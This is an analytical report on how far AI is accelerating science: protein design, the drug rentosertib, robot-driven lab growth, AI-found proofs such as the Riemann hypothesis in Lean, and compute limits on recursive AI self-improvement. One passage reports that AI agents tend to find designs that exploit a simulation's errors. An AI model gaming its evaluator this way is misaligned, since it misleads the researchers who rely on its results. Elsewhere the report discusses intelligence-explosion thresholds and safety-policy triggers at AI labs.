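A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), contrasts the 10.9 percent with the 19 percent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. A difference in targets could account for a gap of that size, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, it is notable that a general-purpose model came close.

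A better hit rate saves time only up to a point. Suppose a laboratory tests one plate of 96 candidates a week. With a hit rate of one in a thousand, it needs 32 plates, or 32 weeks, for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. With a hit rate of 11 percent, it needs only 26 candidates, which fit on one plate and take one week. A perfect hit rate would save money but no more time, because the one plate would still take a week.

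After binding to its target, a protein drug must also avoid affecting other proteins, stay stable, have the intended effect and be safe. If half of the remaining designs fail at each of these four steps, finding a usable protein takes about 150 designs instead of nine.

Simulating candidates before laboratory testing can raise the hit rate, but how much depends largely on how often the simulation is wrong. Suppose that 1,000 candidates in a million work, and that a simulation passes 90 percent of the good candidates and 1 percent of the bad ones. It passes 900 good candidates and 9,990 bad ones, so about one in 12 of those that reach the laboratory will work. If it passes 10 percent of the bad ones, only one in 112 will work, and running the simulation faster does not improve either rate.

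*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends using simulations as filters but not as substitutes for experiments. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulation's errors. A larger search can make this worse by turning up more candidates that look excellent only because the simulation is wrong about them. The paper makes a similar point about old data, such as medical records, which can suggest that a treatment works but usually cannot rule out other explanations.

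Predictions can also accumulate much faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's GNoME database lists up to 2.2 million predicted crystals. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, making them all would take about 1,800 years. It would not be worthwhile either. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* cites a critique by Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that the predictions were at once new, credible and useful. Improving the accuracy of predictions would help much more than adding new ones.

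### Rentosertib

AI sped up only the start of the long process of developing the drug rentosertib. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI helped choose both the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it.

Insilico took 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a drug candidate ready for the final tests before human trials. This stage normally takes at least five or six years, according to Hebenstreit and colleagues, so Insilico was more than three times as fast.

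The rest has gone at a more ordinary pace. The company chose its candidate in early 2021 and began testing it in people within about a year. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the uncertainty was about as large as the difference between the two groups.

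Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient in the Phase 3 trial had received a dose. Even if all goes well, approval is probably another three to four years away, and by then the project will have lasted 10 or 11 years. The project would have lasted 14 or 15 years if the early stage had taken the usual time, so the faster early stage makes the whole project about 1.4 times as fast. Finding the drug instantly would have saved only another 18 months.

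The phase III trial of rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, according to *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界's summary of Insilico Medicine's filing. The trial will follow each patient for 52 weeks and measure how quickly their lung capacity declines.

Enrolling far more patients could in principle make up for a shorter trial. If untreated patients lose 200 millilitres a year and the drug halves the loss, the two groups differ by 100 millilitres after 52 weeks but by only 23 after 12 weeks. Breathing tests vary just as much from day to day in a short trial, and the number of patients needed rises with the inverse square of the difference. The 12-week trial would therefore need about 19 times as many patients, or about 6,000 instead of 320. It would also miss side effects that appear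 later.

But those 52 weeks are only a quarter to a third of the expected wait. The rest goes on finding patients, analysing the data and getting approval. With instant recruitment and review, the same trial could finish in about a year. AI might help find suitable patients, though Tomašev and colleagues doubt that it can fully overcome obstacles such as distance from a trial centre or distrust of medical research.

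### How fast laboratory capacity could grow

Running many more experiments at once takes more laboratories, instruments and people or robots to operate them. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could multiply. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the work, including making more robots.

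The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with full automation and today's physical technology, the first doublings would take about a year, although their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years".

In one of their estimates, Davidson and Hadshar note that American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they could in theory have replaced their own capital in about two years. (Their post misprints both figures as billions.) Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman AI management could make this two to four times faster.

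That starting point is generous, because much of the output is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories. Davidson and Hadshar also accept that labour makes up very roughly half of the cost. If only half of the value were available for new capital, and 7 percent of the old capital wore out each year, the capital stock would grow by 17 percent a year and double in 4.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar reply that robots would cost less than workers and that automated factories could run day and night.

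Their other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. They consider this too optimistic because the robots would also require new factories, which usually take one to two years to build. After adjusting for this and for cheaper AI labour, they again estimate about a year or less.

They also expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. The table uses three doublings, their figure for the whole economy.

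| First doubling time | Growth in ten years at a constant rate | Growth in ten years with acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 32-fold | 256-fold |

Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled in number about every two years when demand was high. If robots did the same, they would add a lot of laboratory capacity over a decade, but most of it would come late. After five years there would be less than six times as many robots as at the start, and a five-year study that began then would take the rest of the decade. Robots being used to build more robots would also be unavailable to run experiments.

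Tomašev and colleagues and DeBardeleben are more sceptical about physical capacity than Davidson and Hadshar, though neither paper is a reply to them. Tomašev and colleagues expect physical testing to remain expensive without heavy investment in scientific infrastructure. They also warn that a few countries control most of the supply of rare earths such as neodymium, which is used in strong magnets, including those in many robots' motors. Large facilities like the Large Hadron Collider take years to build. Robots might speed up construction, but general-purpose robots can't replace the finished instrument.

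The number of patients, which manufacturing cannot increase, also limits how many trials can run at once. If 100,000 people have a disease and 5 percent of them are eligible and willing to join a trial, those 5,000 volunteers are enough for 15 simultaneous trials of rentosertib's size. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to make finding enough volunteers harder in one respect, because treatments tailored to narrower groups of patients leave fewer people for each trial. If doctors divided the disease into ten equally common types, each with its own drugs, each type would have 500 volunteers, enough for only one trial of that size.

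## Mathematics and algorithms, where no physical experiment is needed

In pure mathematics and much of algorithm design, computers can both search for an answer and check it, so researchers don't have to wait for patients, cell cultures or telescope time. Tomašev and colleagues expect such fields to advance faster than the rest of science. The AI results of 2026 give a first idea of how much faster.

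### How a computer checks a proof

Finding proofs faster would help little if checking them stayed slow, and checking a long proof used to take years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After about four years of work, the referees reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales and his collaborators rewrote the proof in a form a computer could check, and finished in 2014.

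Software that does such checking is called a proof assistant, and most of the recent AI results used one called Lean. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

Suppose a mathematician wants to prove in Lean, a proof assistant, that the sum of two even numbers is even. She defines a number n as even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. Her two even numbers are then r + r and s + s, and she has to supply a k that works for their sum. She offers r + s, and Lean's kernel confirms from the rules of addition that (r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s). If she had offered r + r, Lean would have rejected the proof.

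The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so mathematicians can trust an AI's proof without trusting the AI. An AI system can also run the check while it works and find mistakes without waiting for a colleague to read a draft. DeBardeleben notes that OpenAI gave its agents Lean for this purpose.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If the definition above let k be a fraction, every whole number would count as even, and Lean would accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Someone still has to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

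The Riemann hypothesis shows how much time this saves. It is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude, and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at a line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Lean's community certified the proof the next day, according to its notice *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version followed five days after the first, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that computer checks confirmed that too.

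One day is a more than 1,000-fold speed-up over the four years that referees spent on the Kepler conjecture, and the result is more certain.

### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

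Thirty-two problems solved in six months is a rate of 64 a year, 16 times the total for the record year. The average year is a fairer baseline. At most 31 problems were solved in the 34 years to 2025, or about 0.9 a year, so the recent rate is at least 70 times the average.

AI did not reach these numbers mainly by disproving conjectures with a single counterexample. According to djbinder, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

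By this measure, mathematics has been moving much faster than a century of progress per decade. This pace cannot last long, because only 68 problems are left. The number solved per year could double only once more, from 32 to 64, and at that rate the remaining problems would last 13 months. Clearing the whole list would amount to about 110 years of progress at the old average rate, after which the measure would stop working.

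The rate of solving problems may well drop before the list runs out. Suppose AI solves 32 percent of the remaining problems every six months. Starting from 100, it would solve 32, then 22, then 15, so the rate would more than halve within a year even though AI was no worse. New problems would replace the solved ones slowly, because a problem takes years to become one of the most discussed.

The 32 solved problems came from a backlog that had built up over a century or more, so the speed at which they were solved is weak evidence of the future rate of solutions. A more informative measure would be how long problems posed from now on take to be solved. If AI is mainly clearing a backlog, the problems being solved should soon be much younger than those solved in 2026, and there may be fewer of them.

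Some of the results do look like a backlog of unused connections between known methods. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had a trick for replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated to him. But not all of the results recombine known methods. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports her saying that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction.

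### OpenAI's collection of 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of results, so the model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the collection's contents. OpenAI classed about 234 of the 372 problems (63 percent) as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. There are three manuscripts for every fully solved problem, so counting papers would overstate the number of fully solved problems threefold.

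The number of solved problems is not a natural unit either, because results differ so much in importance. For this reason, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts its open problems for testing AI into tiers of significance. Leech and colleagues put at least three of OpenAI's results at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They also report that the collection covers 90 of the 500 problems in a second ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models made that ranking by judging which problem in each pair was more important. The ranking isn't an expert consensus, but the overlap suggests that the burst isn't an artefact of choosing problems by fame.

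Counts of solved problems could mislead even before AI could solve any of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" there in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). That is about 67 a year, but some of the solutions were already years old when the site recorded them.

The 372 results were checked unevenly, and 42 percent came with complete Lean proofs. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026), citing Retraction Watch, reports that within a day OpenAI had retracted three papers and revised 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal for frontier work. They also noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

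That comparison is easy for one of the most important results. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement uses Lean's standard definition of the zeta function and is only nine lines, which a specialist can read in a few minutes. The proof of the full hypothesis superseded this result 45 days later.

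The papers in the collection that build on one another could appear on the same day because they didn't have to wait for experiments. One paper settles whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results in the same release. Four other papers in the collection cite the one on the zeta function. In biology, each step in such a sequence might have taken years. Releasing the results together also carried a risk, since an error in an early result would have undermined the later ones that relied on it.

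### Records that computers can check quickly

The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest network in which no point has more than d links and any two points are at most k steps apart. If d is 3 and k is 2, a point can reach at most 3 others directly and 6 more through them, so the network can't have more than 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points, and a network with 10 exists. For larger values of d and k, the maximum size is usually unknown, and mathematicians keep a public table of the largest networks found. Finding one is hard, but a computer can check it almost at once by measuring the distance between every pair of points.

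DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in this table from January 1 to October 7, 2026, a rate of about 250 a year. They affected 80 of its 126 entries, so 112 of them beat a record set earlier that year. He cautions that reports from earlier years are incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the burst, so a speed-up factor would be guesswork.

The count also ignores the size of each improvement, so a network with one more point counts as much as one with a thousand more. An improvement that took decades can also be small. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Every entry in the degree–diameter table also has an upper limit, like the 10 in the example, so the records cannot keep rising at a steady percentage.

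Elliptic curves are a clearer example of uneven progress. They are given by equations such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and number theorists look for points on them whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A line through two such points usually meets the curve at a third such point, so a few points can generate many others. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate infinite families this way.

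| Date | Record rank (at least) | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Elkies |
| August 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| August 2026 | 30, then 31 | Alpöge and Howell, using Claude |
| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li |

The earlier dates come from *History of elliptic curves rank records*. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell reached ranks 30 and 31 within a few days, with a fairly simple prompt. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) announced rank 32 on October 17. In *High rank elliptic curves with prescribed torsion*, Dujella also credits a second team with reaching rank 32.

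The speed-up factor depends almost entirely on the start date chosen. Raising the record rank of an elliptic curve from 28 to 29 took 18 years. Raising it from 29 to 32 took about two months counting from Claude's first record, which is over 300 times faster per rank. Counting from August 2024, when people found the rank 29 curve, it was about 25 times faster per rank.

A record is quick to check. *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 points for the October curve, and a computer can confirm that each satisfies the equation and that they are independent. But number theorists mainly want to know whether ranks have a limit, and no list of examples can show that they don't. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 and that the main question remains open. AI made an old method much more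 productive but did not supply the new idea the problem seems to need.

### What becomes scarce

DeBardeleben thinks a "scarcity inversion" is likely. Scientific institutions grew up around a shortage of expert time, but if machines make reasoning plentiful, he argues, the scarce steps will be choosing worthwhile questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing which claims the evidence supports, and deciding what to do about them. In mathematics, he expects formalisation, review, correction and absorption into the literature to limit progress.

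He argues that some tasks depend on things reasoning can't supply. A model can't deduce a measurement that nobody has made, confer an institution's authority, or accept responsibility for a decision. This is his answer to the objection that AI should also make selection and validation easy, since both consist largely of reasoning.

This answer works well for a materials laboratory but less well for mathematics, which needs no measurements and whose theorems are true regardless of anyone's authority. Formalisation, the first item on DeBardeleben's list, was already becoming easy as he wrote, and the Riemann proof was already in Lean when it appeared. The objection therefore seems largely right about checking whether proofs are correct, but the other limits are harder to dismiss.

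Computing cost is a limit mainly for the hardest problems. OpenAI reports that an average result in its collection took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That excludes failed attempts. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in the summer, it gave the cost of the successes but not the number of failures, as the software blogger Willison (2026) pointed out. If each of the 4,000 attempts in the October figures cost as much as a successful one, the total was $0.4 million to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. That is cheap compared with a mathematician's salary. But OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents for its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and its zeta function result did not come from the standard three-hour procedure.

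Mathematicians may run short of good questions before they run short of computing power. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA whom Willison quotes, warns that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush to solve it first with AI. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising directions secret, which would slow others who might have built on them.

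Joining the rush to solve open problems with AI models takes very little effort. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) says someone can give a model a link to a problem, add a few words of encouragement and come back in an hour or two. He calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field".

AI could write millions of new conjectures, but questions whose answers would lead to further discoveries would still be scarce. AI has so far been poor at choosing such questions, although the evidence comes from other sciences. DeBardeleben cites a system that generated ideas by linking concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point. In another study, language models judged scientific hypotheses less well than a simple score based on a model's confidence, and that score was itself far from reliable.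 These results are early, and AI could get better at choosing questions as quickly as it got better at proving theorems.

Human understanding is the slowest step. Grossman once asked a specialist how many people in the world could follow her work, and the answer was 20 or 30. If a field with 25 such experts received ten major proofs on the same day, and each proof took three people four months to absorb, the work would total 120 person-months. That would occupy the entire field full-time for almost five months. Lean can certify all ten proofs in the meantime, but the experts would still have to study them to understand why they work.

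Whether this limits progress depends on what mathematics is for. The mathematician William Thurston held that mathematics produces understanding rather than theorems, and Bessis takes up this view in *The fall of the theorem economy*. In *Slow Maths*, Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares the use of AI to doping in sport. She thinks the trouble began earlier, when mathematicians started to reward each other for prizes and publication counts.

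Aaronson makes a more practical case. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he is sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them would find some. He concedes that AI could also understand and apply those ideas. Some papers in OpenAI's collection build on one another, which suggests that this has begun. If so, slow human reading would limit what people know but not how fast theorems accumulate.

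Some mathematicians are already redirecting their effort. In August, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to try to solve open problems, with $1 million in computing credits from Anthropic. Several thousand people signed an open letter against it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the organisers and their critics then agreed on a different task, finding new proofs of old results. One candidate is a theorem from 1963 whose proof is correct but more than 250 pages long and very hard to understand.

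## AI research, where experiments need computing power

AI research falls between mathematics and biology in how much experiments slow it down. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to divide or patients to fall ill. But most experiments involve training or running a model, which occupies expensive chips for minutes to months. Experimental compute, the computing power used for these experiments, limits AI developers much as laboratory space limits chemists.

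*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. But the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continue, the number of runs of the largest size that the world's chips could carry out will fall by about a quarter each year.

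Researchers avoid most full-size runs by testing an idea on a small model and extrapolating, which works better for some ideas than for others. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that better pretraining algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Over five years, the same ideas would cut compute about 8-fold in small tests but nearly 100-fold at full size, so a company that tested only small models would discard some of its best ideas.

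The largest full-size runs also take three to four months, according to outside estimates reported in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of comments on the forum LessWrong. If each run has to build on the results of the last, a company can complete only three or four a year, however many AI agents it uses.

### Estimating the elasticity from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace experimental compute. They started from the idea production function and split research effort into compute (K) and labour (L):

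dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and F combines the two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ.

A company's response to prices reveals σ. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily use one in place of the other will buy far more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. If companies minimise their costs, then

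ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (The periods they list for the four companies add up to only 25.) They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, companies use about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages. Thinking and compute would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

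Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

E = x × K / T

T is the compute used for training, and x measures how much researchers save by extrapolating from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

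Both answers can come from the same numbers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per employee. The company looks like it can easily substitute compute for labor. But if its training runs have also become six times larger, it can run only as many near-frontier experiments per employee as before, and each one costs three times as much (six times the compute at half the price). The company has paid three times as much per experiment without running fewer per employee, which suggests that it has no substitute for experiments.

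The weakest assumption concerns research compute, for which Whitfill and Wu had almost no data. A news report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This makes E constant by assumption, so experiments per employee can change only when headcount changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The ratio is also in doubt because Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments that year and 10 percent for final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed the same from year to year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

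The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold under which a shortage of compute eventually caps progress.

The table shows how much this matters if AI multiplies the amount of thinking while experimental compute stays the same. In the table, thinking has a share of one third because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

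| Input and data | Elasticity | Research output with 4 times the thinking | With 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier experiments | 0 | no change | no change |
| Raw compute, other price method | 0.89 | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| Raw compute, since 2020 | 1.49 | 1.7 times | 62 times |
| Raw compute, main estimate | 2.58 | 1.8 times | 175 times |

The three estimates for raw compute give nearly the same result when the amount of thinking increases fourfold, but their results differ by a factor of 30 when it increases a thousandfold. The modest speed-ups that companies see today are therefore weak evidence of which estimate would hold for the enormous increases in AI labour that forecasters expect.

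AI could also loosen the limit by raising x. If a model could predict full-size results from small tests better than people can, researchers could learn more from the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so their estimates can't account for this effect.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

Better algorithms make AI systems better at research, and those systems may then find still better algorithms. Several economists have asked whether this loop could keep speeding up progress even if compute and human staff stopped growing. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this requires φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1, and φ > 1 if σ is below 1. They find φ > 1 implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced runaway progress without AI.

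Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value of σ. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates on its own if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the first number at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points on that scale.

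The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. At that rate, seven points would roughly triple research effort, which is enough to produce the next tripling of efficiency.

So far the effect looks smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of 9 percent a point. A gain of 15 percent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

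They describe the calculation as rough, and its result depends heavily on the first number. The highest estimate they cite, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, would lower the threshold to between 7 and 8 percent, below the observed 9. They also think the effect of each point has been increasing.

An acceleration could also be temporary. If AI can improve only the steps that use half of a training run's compute, Amdahl's law limits the saving to a factor of two. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

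Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI progress into the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of compute. In his model, neither kind of progress is enough alone. People become the bottleneck if AI does more work per unit of compute but can't do more of the tasks, and the company has to spread the same chips over more work if AI can do more tasks but isn't more efficient.

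Each kind of progress must therefore outpace the growth in research effort that produces it. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates the ratio of progress to growth in effort at 1.07, since AI's efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. For the share of tasks, he gets a ratio of 3.45 from METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

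The model leaves out experimental compute, which probably makes its results too optimistic. Tadepalli measures past research effort by staff alone, but compute grew faster than staff. If compute counts as two thirds of effort and grew 3.3-fold a year, the efficiency ratio falls from 1.07 to about 0.85. The weakness in the figure for tasks is its assumption that the time a task takes a person determines whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian found that this relationship is uneven.

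### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

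The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3. The index has no natural doubling, so "twice as fast" means models gained twice as many points a year.

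METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup. AI would then have contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without its help progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

Growth in compute still accounts for much of the progress, even if it didn't cause the acceleration. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms produced 46 percent of the growth in METR's task lengths and more compute produced the rest. If the same split applied to Anthropic's scores, and compute kept growing at its old pace, the rate of algorithmic progress must have nearly tripled to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. If compute then stopped growing, total progress would slow to about 1.4 times its old rate. This calculation is rough because it combines two different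 measures, but it shows how much a chip shortage could slow progress even at a company whose AI had sped up its research.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

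In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, nostalgebraist questions whether AI assistance caused the recent speedup in AI progress. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. AI assistance would not easily explain why each company sped up only once. Anthropic may have adopted the same change in training later.

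Epoch AI has also noted that several things changed around the time reasoning models appeared, including how much compute models used to answer questions. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. METR may have seen evidence that AI mattered more afterwards, but Anthropic has redacted any such evidence.

A one-off improvement could also account for part of the rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, which would still be a large acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A forecaster extending the trend from 1.9 would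 get a very different answer from one starting at 1.63.

Small differences also matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document called exceeding a factor of two "plausible", and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. The policy counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. In early November, Anthropic said in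 a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different measure that doesn't depend on benchmark questions. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should track this loss because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text.

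GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a test set taken from OpenAI's code, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model that made major discoveries in mathematics reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the models typically gave the right token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

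In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Part of that ratio comes from an unusually slow start. OpenAI took about a year or less to go from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which lowered the loss by 0.08. At the fitted slow rate, that drop would have taken three and a half years. The loss can't have fallen much between GPT-4 and early 2026. gw's explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then used two years of research at once in the model it finished around March 2026, and after that had plenty of compute for further increases in size. On this account, people did most of the work and AI need not have contributed much. The published losses don't rule this out.

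Pachocki also wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. If that avalanche is still to come, AI's own discoveries were probably not the main cause of the fall in 2026.

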